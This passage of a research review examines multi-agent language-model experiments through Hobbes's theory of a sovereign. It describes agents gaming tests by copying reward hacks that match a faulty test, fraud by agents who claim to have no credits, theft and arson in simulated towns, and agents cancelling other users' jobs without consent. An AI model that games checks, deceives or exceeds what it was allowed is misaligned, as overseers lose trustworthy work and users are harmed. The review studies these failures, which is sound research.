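|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation with more history | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

The trust game makes every mechanism look better than it is. Once the first player invests, the two players' total payoff is the same whether the second shares the returns or keeps them, so the outcome counts as full cooperation even when the second player cheats the first.

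Repetition worked much less well in the three-player public goods game than in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, although the incentives are the same. The chance of another round was 80%, above the threshold of one half needed to sustain cooperation in both games. But with three players, an agent that stops contributing in order to punish a cheat also punishes the innocent player. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen also often defected in the first round, when they had nothing to retaliate for.

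Reputation did worst, even though the software supplied true records, which gossip might not. The models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no record. More history made the results worse, perhaps because a past defection can be either cheating or a just punishment, and a model reading the record has to work out which. This is a serious weakness for the theory of repeated dealings, since agents on an open network will mostly meet new partners.

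However, Tewolde and colleagues also tested a stag hunt, where the mechanisms ranked in almost the reverse order. The payoff was 5 if everyone cooperated. The average payoff was 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediators, 4.79 with repetition and 4.96 with simple reputation. So accurate records of past behaviour nearly solved the problem of Hobbes's modest agents, which would cooperate if they didn't doubt each other, but did little for agents that could gain by cheating.

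The researchers also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned most. Without a mechanism, the gain fell to 2%. It rose to 99% or more with repetition, mediators and contracts, because models that handled the mechanism badly, chiefly GPT-4o and Qwen, lost users. The researchers could not do this for reputation. The calculation covered only the six models, so it does not show what would happen if somebody introduced a model built to exploit the others.

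### What the agents agreed to

In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract that makes a defector pay its partner more than 1 works like an enforcer's fine of that size. Each agent proposed a contract, the group voted, and the winning contract took effect if everybody accepted it. In 94% of public goods games and 81% of prisoner's dilemmas, the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did.

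The terms were not always fair. Over the four games, Gemini without reasoning earned 114% of the gain from universal cooperation, while Claude earned 56%. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed, though its results varied widely from run to run. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". The folk theorem for commitment devices allows lopsided agreements like those Claude accepted.

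*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer task. Two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step, and each starts with chips of only one colour. In one version they can promise to pay for some of each other's later steps, but nothing enforces the promise. In others they first negotiate a contract. Then either software transfers the chips or points, or a second language model reads the negotiation and decides which steps the agreement covers.

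Contracts could produce better joint results than ordinary trading. The six models did poorly on boards where only one player needed help, and the scoring may be one reason. The player who needs no help can earn up to 70 points alone. Giving its partner one chip can raise the partner's score from 0 to 75, but the giver loses 5 points, so it has no reason to help for nothing. Where the players can trade chips directly, the partner can give something back at once, such as two chips for one. Where they can only promise to cover each other's later steps, whoever covers a step first has to trust the other, which is Hobbes's problem of who performs first. A contract removes the need for that trust. For example, the partner can commit to giving 10 points when it finishes, which leaves both players better off. Software then transfers the points automatically, so the partner can't back out.

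### Laws for a shared fishery

Agents can also try to govern a resource they all depend on. In GovSim, a 2024 experiment with shared fisheries and pastures, only a small fraction of language models avoided exhausting the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to the models' inability to reason about the long-term effects of what they took.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, added laws to this experiment. Five copies of a model share a lake and fish it for up to twelve rounds. The fish they leave double each round, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 units a round or it starves. The agents can write laws as short programs, which software tests before they vote on them. If a majority approves a law, software applies it in every later round, and nobody can disobey. Rehm ran eight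 models five times each in three versions of the lake and counted a community as surviving if it lasted all twelve rounds and nobody starved.

| Lasting yield of the lake (five agents need 35) | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.5% | 75% |
| 32.5 | 5% | 5% |
| 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Even the improvement in the first row may be luck. After Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

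In the harshest version, the lake can feed four agents but not five. A community could save itself by removing one member early, and the agents often proposed this. But when the preview of a law named the agent it would remove, the law passed only 1.6% of the time. In a controlled test, voters approved the same law in 8% of cases when the ballot named a victim for immediate removal, and in 55% when the removal would come later and the ballot named nobody.

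These communities had perfect enforcement but lacked agreement on a law. Eggers's two starving people have the same problem, because a rule that leaves one of them without food is not in that person's interest. Giving the community a reserve of 100 units raised survival from 2.5% to 27.5%. In ten of the eleven successful runs, all five agents survived because they voted to share out the reserve. An enforcer is of limited use to agents that cannot agree who should go without, and relieving the shortage may help them more.

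### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that models trained to reason at length cooperate less. In its public goods game, seven copies of a model each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common pool. They can also join a group whose members may spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Llama-3.3-70B, which does not reason at length, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in a similar experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

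But these models differ in many ways besides reasoning. Comparing settings of the same model is cleaner, and there the pattern reverses. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens with low reasoning effort, 11.1 with medium and 12.6 with high, but its payoffs fell from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0. Punishing cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Without punishments, contributions of 12.6 would have left each agent with about 47.5 tokens. With high effort, agents enforcing their own rules lost more through punishment than they gained by cooperating, and ended with less than the 40 tokens each would have received if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

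Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defected in single games with or without reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, cooperated about half the time. Gemini also earned similar amounts with and without reasoning under repetition, mediators and contracts. In Rehm's harshest fishery, extended reasoning raised survival from 2.5% to 27.5%, but all eleven surviving communities had removed members. Reasoning seems to make models better at finding what serves their goal under the rules they face, whether that is defection or, under a suitable contract, cooperation.

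### Who did the enforcing

In several of these experiments, the experimenter's software did what Hobbes wanted a sovereign to do.

| Mechanism | Change in cooperation | Who or what made cheating costly | What the software guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 7% to 59% of the possible gain | The partner | The same partner and a true memory of its moves |
| Reputation | 7% to 23% or 32% | Later partners | True records that no agent could escape |
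| Mediator | 7% to 70% | The software | The mediator played as announced |
| Contract | 7% to 80% | The software | Every payment went through |
| Open code or strategies | No comparison with hidden code | The other side's program or text | The code or text on show was the one in use |
| Agents' own punishments | No comparison without them | The other agents | No target could resist or hit back at once |
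| Laws in the fishery | Survival from 52.5% to 75% with plenty of fish, no clear change with too few | The software | Nobody could disobey |

The strong results for contracts and mediators therefore support enforcement built into the environment, but they don't show that agents can keep their covenants without a power to enforce them. The same is true of Glass's game, where Claude held every player to its published strategy.

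The results for repetition are the best evidence for peace without an enforcer, because the agents themselves did the retaliating. Repetition raised the scores of all six models that Tewolde and colleagues tested, by between 45 and 63 percentage points. GPT-4o gained more from repetition than from mediators or contracts, which it often handled badly. Gemini gained most from contracts, and Claude from mediators.

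Even in the repeated games, the software removed the dangers that worry Hobbes most. No agent could destroy its partner, change its name or leave with the proceeds, so every victim survived and could retaliate against the agent that had wronged it. When the agents changed partners each round, as strangers on an open network would, they lost roughly half of the gains from repetition, even though they still had accurate records.

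## Does a ruler bring peace in simulated societies?

In the experiments so far, the researchers decided in advance whether there would be an enforcer. Hobbes also predicted that people would create one themselves, by submitting to a single power to escape the war. To test this, a simulation has to let agents both attack one another and submit.

### Nine agents and a ruler

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation of this kind, run on GPT-3.5. The researchers have since revised their account of it. Nine agents each start with 2 units of food and 10 units of land, and eat 1 unit of food a day. Once a day, an agent can farm, offer a trade, give something away or try to rob another agent. The victim either fights back or concedes. An agent that concedes becomes the robber's subordinate permanently, and the robber is supposed to protect it in return.

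The researchers ran this baseline version four times, and each time all nine agents ended up under one ruler. In the run they describe in detail, robberies at first made up more than 60% of actions, and the last agent submitted on day 21. The researchers then varied the settings. Over 85 runs, they compared how agents behaved before and after a single ruler emerged.

| Share of all actions | Before | After |
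|---|---|---|
| Robberies | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Trade offers that the other agent accepted | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Hobbes would have predicted the fall in robbery, but the trade figures fit his theory less well. The agents offered more trades under a ruler but were no more likely to accept them. They accepted 30% of offers, compared with 33% before.

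### Why one ruler was bound to emerge

Each submission permanently joins two groups, because a ruler that submits to another agent brings all its subordinates along and the rules don't allow groups to split. Nine independent agents therefore become a single group after exactly eight submissions. As long as there is some chance of a submission each day, one agent will eventually rule all the others. This takes an average of 21 days if the daily chance is 38%, and 800 days if it is 1%.

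Suppose instead that groups could split, and that a split was as likely as a merger on any given day. The number of groups would vary between one and nine, and there would be a single ruler only one-ninth of the time. If splits were half as likely as mergers, there would be a single ruler about half the time. Hobbes held that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them, so the simulation's rule is stricter than his.

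*The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) simulates 30 language-model agents that form and re-form groups. Agents can lose the right to rejoin a group, but the simulation restores it at random. Otherwise, their choices would narrow over time, and the groups could break up regardless of what the agents wanted.

The ruler in Dai and colleagues' simulation did not have to be especially strong, either. In about two-thirds of pairs, the stronger agent would win no more than 57% of fights, which resembles the rough equality Hobbes described. But agents are prompted to concede only after losing many times to the same opponent, and when fights are this even, a run of defeats is mostly bad luck.

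That instruction also helps explain the effect of memory. Agents normally remembered the last 30 events they took part in. When they remembered only one, a single ruler took more than 90 days on average to emerge, and the researchers also discuss a case in which none did. They conclude that agents with longer memories recognise the advantage of submitting sooner. However, an agent that remembers only one event cannot know that it has lost many times, so the instruction gives it no grounds to concede. Across 83 runs, the correlation between memory length and the time to a single ruler was −0.38, so memory accounted for only about 15% of the variation.

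### Why the agents fought

The prompts scripted much of the early violence too. They describe each agent as self-centred, suspicious of others and free of ethical restraints. They also state that glory matters more than self-preservation and that an agent can gain food by robbing others at the start.

The agents had little need to rob. A day's farming yielded the amount of land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, so 10 units of land produced 5 units of food on average, five times what an agent ate. The instructions therefore probably caused the early robberies more than hunger did. Dai and colleagues accept that they have not reproduced Hobbes's psychology and call their result a "structurally Hobbesian dynamic".

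Each agent also had numerical scores for aggressiveness and covetousness, but these made little difference to what happened. One reason may be that the prompt gives the range for covetousness as 1.1 to 1.6, while the formula that generates the scores puts only about 4% of agents in that range.

The randomness of the model's answers mattered much more. A language model picks each word from a list of likely ones, and a setting called top-p controls how far down the list it can go. With top-p at 0.5, which keeps the model close to its most likely answers, the agents only robbed and resisted. With top-p near 1, some answers were nonsense, such as choosing to "party" or "inherit".

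Dai and colleagues treat the more predictable agents as more rational because they wrote the prompts to make the rational choice the most likely answer. If they are right, this result counts against Hobbes's view that reason leads people to seek peace. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5's most likely response to these prompts was to fight, and that agents submitted only when the model gave a less likely response.

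### What changed under the ruler

Part of the fall in resisted robbery follows by definition. Subordinates may not refuse their ruler anything, so the ruler's robberies never count as resisted. Subordinates also may not act against the ruler. Nine agents form 72 possible pairs of robber and victim, and these two rules affect the 16 that include the ruler. The other 56 pairs are between subordinates, so the two rules cannot account for the whole fall.

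It is unclear why the subordinates stopped robbing one another. Punishment is an unlikely explanation, because the ruler has the same four actions as everyone else and none of them is a punishment, although the ruler could rob an offender. Subordinates read in their prompts that their ruler will punish outsiders who rob them and members who cheat in a trade, but the prompts contain nothing about members who rob each other. The agents may have become more peaceful because they read that they now belonged to a group, or because they had learned from weeks of experience that farming was worthwhile. The experiment had no comparison group of agents that could never submit, which would have helped separate these explanations from the effect of the ruler.

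Subordinates' property may not have been safe despite the low robbery rate. After a ruler emerged, unresisted robberies made up 2.7% of actions. If the ruler committed all of them, it robbed someone about one day in four.

### Voting for a sovereign

In Long's 2019 Civilization Game, agents create a sovereign by voting rather than by losing fights. Four agents move around a grid of 16 squares, claim the squares they cross and earn a point per turn for each square they hold. An agent that enters another's territory gains 10 points, and the victim loses 25. When Long played the resulting strategies against each other, about two-thirds of 15 runs had the payoffs of an assurance game, in which agents defect out of fear rather than greed.

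The agents use Q-learning, a method in which an agent estimates how much each action is worth in each situation and corrects the estimates by trial and error. Ordinary Q-learners improved slowly and never settled into peace. Long then added three features based on Hobbes:

- Each agent learns from the others' moves as if it had made them itself.
- The agents regularly vote on whether to defer to a sovereign. If a majority agrees, nobody can move until the next vote, so nobody can invade.
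- After a successful vote, the sovereign gives every agent 15 points. After a failed one, those who voted to defer lose 10.

In three trials of 250,000 steps, invasions fell to zero. But the agents only had to learn to vote for the sovereign, and they received a large reward for doing so. The sixteen squares gave the four agents an average of at most 4 points each per round, so the sovereign's gift made up nearly four-fifths of their points. The gift was also worth more than an invasion, and no agent had to give up points to fund it.

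The comparison was also uneven, because the ordinary Q-learners could receive the sovereign's rewards but could not learn from them. Long did not test the three features separately. The sovereign is part of the game's software, not an agent, so it is never weak, mistaken or greedy. The result shows that simple agents can learn to choose an enforcer when the benefits are large and reliable, which is a much easier problem than the one Hobbes posed.

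### Rulers who take and leaders who persuade

Some newer simulations also compare societies with and without government. *MASS* (2026) reports that agents put about 23% of their resources into conflict under anarchy and less than 10% once a government had emerged. Like Dai and colleagues' study, it compares earlier and later periods, so it has the same weakness. *Law in Silico* (2025) includes a version without working law, in which a company cuts its three workers' wages and its spending on their safety. But the company is far stronger than the workers, so this is closer to life under an unchecked ruler than to a state of nature among equals.

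*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* tests unchecked power directly. Four copies of a model draw on a shared pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles each round, up to the original amount. In one version the four are equals. In the others, one copy chooses last, either as a boss with the same limit as everyone else or as a king who may take everything left. The table gives the average for the six models in the main comparison, which each played every version five times.

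| Version | Games in which the pool lasted 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| Equals | 90% |
| Boss | 47% |
| King | 23% |
| King who also announces the size of the pool and may lie | 13% |

Hobbes argued that a monarch's private interest is the same as the public's, because no king can be rich if his subjects are poor. That is true in this game, where each player's payoff is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. If all four take $15 a round, the pool refills completely and each earns 20 a round, or 240 over the game. A king who takes the remaining $75 in the first round earns 25 and ends the game. Yet GPT-4o-mini, playing the king, took 96% of what was left on average, even though it nearly always chose the sustainable plan when the researchers asked in a separate test.

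A shared interest was therefore not enough to make these kings rule well. But they could not punish anyone else for taking too much, so they were more like Hobbes's dominators than his sovereign. The experiment gives a reason to be wary of giving an agent unlimited power, but it does not show how well a ruler with the power to punish would keep order.

Leaders can help a group even when they have no power to compel anyone. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added leaders to a shared fishery that could last up to six rounds. A leader proposes a plan, reports what everyone caught and opens the discussion, but each agent decides how much to fish. Across three models, groups with elected leaders lasted 128.6% longer than those without and caught 55.4% more fish.

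It mattered a great deal who led. The table shows the results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents with instructions to be truthful.

| Leadership | Average rounds survived | Groups that lasted all six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 0% |
| Permanent leader told to outdo the others | 1.1 | 0% |
| Permanent leader told to favour the group | 5.8 | 90% |
| Elected leaders | 4.5 | 63% |

Groups with a good permanent leader did better than groups with elections, but groups with a bad one did worse than groups with no leader. A group that cannot tell which kind it will get has a reason to keep the power to replace its leader, a power Hobbes would have denied it. The comparison with leaderless groups is confounded, though, because half the agents in the groups with elections were candidates with their own personalities, and the altruistic ones tended to fish less whether or not they won.

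### Power to make law

In the fishery that could feed only four of its five members, Rehm gave one agent the power to make binding laws. Letting this dictator skip the vote raised the number of communities that survived without starvation from one in 40 to six in 40, a difference that could be due to chance. The dictators ended the deadlock over who should leave by enacting every proposed law that removed a member, whereas majorities had approved only 3.4% of such proposals.

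However, the average number of agents left at the end rose only from 0.45 to 0.47. Acting early may have mattered more than who had the authority to act. All seven communities that first removed a member in the opening three rounds survived, compared with one of the six that first did so in round six or later. Rehm cautions that communities healthy enough to act early might have survived anyway.

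A group can also enforce its rules collectively, without a ruler. In the fishery described in *Restitution Over Deterrence*, one greedy outsider wiped out the fish within two or three rounds despite social pressure. When the group could return an offender's catch to the water by majority vote, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models.

Whether agents would choose to live under an enforcer seems to depend on the model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their public goods game on an experiment in which people increasingly moved from a group without punishments to one with them. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models played the game, GPT-4o joined the group with punishments and cooperated, while reasoning models preferred the group without punishments and exploited it.

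### What a fair test would need

Small changes in the rules of a simulation can have large effects even when nobody is in charge. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, had the same models trade the same goods under five sets of market rules. They achieved 88.6% of the possible gains when a central system matched their bids, but only 56.4% when they bargained in random pairs. The best model under one set of rules could be among the worst under another. A fair test of Hobbes's claim therefore has to change only whether there is a ruler, and it should use several current models.

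A test also has to separate the effect of a ruler's power from the effect of describing that power in the prompt. Researchers could randomly assign identical groups to four conditions.

| | The ruler can punish | Nobody can punish |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt announces a ruler who punishes robbery | Announced power | Empty threat |
| The prompt mentions no ruler | Power that agents must discover | No ruler |

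If robbery fell just as much under an empty threat as under announced power, the wording would explain the drop. If it fell in the third condition after agents had seen robbers lose more than they took, that would be good evidence for Hobbes's explanation. The ruler should be an agent that gives up something to punish others, and the researchers should count anything the ruler takes from its subjects as robbery.

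Testing whether agents submit to a ruler voluntarily requires different rules. Agents should be able to leave a ruler and to choose shared enforcement or no enforcement instead. Their instructions should describe an ordinary task and not tell them to seek glory or distrust strangers.

Finally, the researchers should take away the ruler's power partway through. Yehia and colleagues point out that none of the enforcement studies they reviewed did this. If robbery returned, the ruler's power had probably kept the peace. If it did not, the agents may have learned to trust one another and needed a ruler only at first.

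## Does peace survive in mixed populations?

Most experiments so far put copies of a single model together. On an open network, a peaceful agent will also meet agents built on other models, and some of those may be aggressive. The distrust models predict that a few aggressors can be enough to make everyone else attack. In one unravelling calculation, as few as 2% of agents were enough.

Hobbes explains such a collapse by fear. But bad behaviour can also spread by imitation, when agents copy a rule-breaker who did them no harm. A group can even fail without any bad agents if each member treats a shared problem as somebody else's job, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. An enforcer that calms frightened agents may do nothing about imitation or neglect, so it matters which of the three caused the collapse.

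### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for up to 15 days. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents constantly lose energy and die if it runs out. Recharging takes credits, which agents can steal or earn through grants that the others vote on. They can also punch one another and set fire to buildings. The towns' laws forbid theft, assault and arson, and agents can pass new laws if 70% of them agree.

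The researchers work for Emergence AI, the company that built the simulation, and the crime totals below come from its announcement, *Emergence World*. The totals count only successful punches, thefts and arsons. The company ran each town several times and reports one representative run of each.

| Town | Crimes | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
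| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

The deaths are poor evidence of war, because no attack in these towns kills its victim directly. Agents die only when they run out of energy or the others vote to remove them. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but died because they neglected their own survival. The Gemini and Grok towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day, yet all the Gemini agents survived and all the Grok agents died.

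As in *Artificial Leviathan*, the prompts encouraged some of the violence. According to the prompts, agents needed influence and could gain it by asserting dominance, for example with a punch, although the same passage described physical violence as criminal. Each town also had a "conflict mediator" with instructions to manufacture conflict. In the Grok town, another agent punched the mediator on the first day, the mediator punched back within a minute, and a chain of threats and thefts followed. But every town had the same rules and roles, so the prompts alone cannot explain why the Claude agents committed no crimes.

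Angelo (2026) called Claude the safest of the models in the headline of *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, but the crime count leaves out fraud. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' messages against the record of credits and confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town where an agent begged for credits by claiming to have none when it still had some. That was more than in any other town, though a lie told to five agents counts as five cases.

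### Who committed the crimes in the mixed town

The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two GPT-5-mini agents and two Claude agents. Akkil and colleagues' breakdown of the town's offences by agent adds up to 237, not the 352 in the company's announcement. The table compares how often each model offended in its own town and in the mixed one.

| Model | Offences per 100 actions, own town | Offences per 100 actions, mixed town |
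|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude | 0 | 0.04 |

Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 offences. The other eight agents committed 21 between them, so the two persistent aggressors did not turn the rest into aggressors.

Emergence AI instead suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, and reports that Claude agents adopted coercive tactics in mixed populations. The details of the case do not fit this explanation well. A single agent, Kade, committed all three of the Claude agents' offences, on the tenth day, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the town library twice. Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice, but did not attack a peaceful agent or commit arson. Kade was retaliating against a known attacker, as theorists of repeated games would expect and as Locke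 would have allowed.

Fear did not spread, perhaps partly because the victims could recover. In the assurance game with hidden dominators, if a fifth of the population always attacks, modest agents should attack too only if a betrayed cooperator loses more than 3, the value of mutual peace. In these towns, a thief takes at most ten credits and a fire closes a building for four hours. The agents also knew one another, and the victim of a theft and any bystanders learned who the thief was, so an agent could guard against Flora without suspecting the other eight. The distrust models are about strangers who cannot tell aggressors from peaceful agents, and a town with anonymous attackers and permanent losses would test them much better.

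The Grok agents were far more peaceful in the mixed town than in their own, the opposite of what the distrust models predict. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour of the law-abiding majority restrained them. Grok agents may instead fight mostly when somebody fights back, since each had nine Grok neighbours in their own town but only two in the mixed one. One run with three Grok agents is too little evidence to decide between these explanations.

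Seven of the mixed town's ten agents died. Its crime total stopped rising at about the time of those deaths, so the calm at the end is not evidence that the agents had reformed. The agents in these simulations had a way to create an enforcer. According to ThePrint, which quotes *The Guardian*, agents worried about others' behaviour drafted an "agent removal act" that allowed a 70% vote to delete an agent, and Mira voted for its own deletion. With ten agents alive, a removal needs seven votes, so any four agents can protect an offender.

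### Cheating by example

The agents in the towns had many ways to get by without crime. Imitation is more dangerous when agents can succeed only by breaking a rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution fails. The rules barred agents from tailoring their code to the tests and required them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. An agent cheated if it wrote code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

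Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. When that code included a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Fear of exploitation cannot explain this, because one agent's cheating took nothing from another.

Cheating could also start without a bad agent. In the first round, when there was no earlier cheating to copy, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which stated that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests.

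Agents may copy an accepted cheat because its acceptance looks like permission, or because it shows them how to pass a test that they could not pass honestly. Vaid found evidence for both reasons. Agents were much more likely to copy a cheat marked as accepted in the record than the same cheat marked as rejected, but most still copied the rejected one. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

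The effect of seeing one accepted cheat differed greatly between models. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This resistance may not hold for other Claude models, since Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.7 far more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats from a teammate's code.

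Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 honest ones, and no code was marked as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheats grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

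The planted cheat cannot have directly caused all the cheating in that first round, because it had only six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 agents that Vaid had not planted. Seeing honest teammates fail may also have led agents to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. Cheating probably began in several places and then passed between neighbours. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread also depends heavily on the task.

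### When the whole is nobody's job

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) studied teams with no bad agents and no conflicts between agents' goals. A manager split a task among eight coders, and all nine ran on the same Claude model. In one task, they wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both, so the results showed which requirement the agents gave up.

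Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents running on the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and about one for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models do not always have larger gaps, though. When the task was to build a news recommender without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

The sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients and to fix it when they did notice. Many coders kept to their own part of the work. The differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically account for 84% of the gap. That figure may be too high, because the language model that looked for these behaviours in the transcripts knew how well each program had done. The link was also weaker for the news recommender. Still, neither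 fear nor a bad example is a likely cause of the failure, which happened even though every team had a manager.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closer to Hobbes's situation, because each agent works for a different user and the users compete for something scarce. In one environment, 4 to 16 agents share a computing budget too small for all their users' jobs, and any agent can cancel another's jobs. The table shows the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result.

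| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serving all users | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that cannot | 7% | 2% |

Many agents did nothing, although a frightened agent in this position should rush to use the budget before the others do. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%, which leaves fewer than two active agents in a team of 16. An idle agent let down its own user, so this differs from the familiar problem of witnesses who leave punishment to others.

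Agents built on GPT and Qwen models did attack, cancelling or cutting back other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per session on average, while Opus 5 agents never did. Sessions with such takeovers usually produced more valuable work than sessions of the same scenario without them. This may be because agents that cancel less important jobs are at least setting priorities, though possibly harming the users whose jobs they cancel.

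In another environment, an innocent failure could look like betrayal. Agents placed a group order or booking, and one user had made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The purchasing agent had nearly always been sent the request, but the message reached its working context before it paid only 47% to 67% of the time. If the user's agent concluded that the purchasing agent had ignored the request on purpose, a message delay could lead to distrust.

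### What would help in each case

Hobbes's remedy for fear is a large enough penalty. It works best when everyone knows about it, because agents can then stop fearing one another. None of these four studies tests such a penalty on agents that fear one another.

Publicising a punishment can backfire when the problem is imitation, because it also publicises the offence. In one of Vaid's experiments, telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a teammate's cheat and that the teammate was penalised cut the copying rate only from 96% to 68%. Hobbes could reply that the agents did not know how large the penalty was or whether they would face it themselves. But warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early enough. When nobody had marked the cheat as accepted, 61 of 80 agents copied a single cheat in the record. One warning in the team's chat reduced that to 12, and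 two warnings reduced it to 2. After the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents copied it despite a warning. An enforcer that wants to stop imitation should therefore check work before approving it. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would also help.

Restarting agents may also help. Within one conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

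The most reliable remedy Srinivasan and colleagues found for diffused responsibility was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not work reliably, and neither did requiring them to report concerns to the manager. A central authority that relies on such reports is of little use if no agent considers it their job to report problems.

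In the shared-budget environment, Paliskara and colleagues found that adding a leader improved Claude teams of every size, even when the leader could only give advice. For group orders, letting only a leader check out worked no better than having the team try again. Blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages did help. Opus 5 teams then got right 73% of the orders they had previously got wrong, compared with 46% when they just tried again.

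Advice may have been enough for the Claude teams because their agents rarely interfered with one another. The researchers did not add leaders to the GPT and Qwen teams, whose agents often cancelled one another's jobs. A leader of those teams would probably need the power to stop this.
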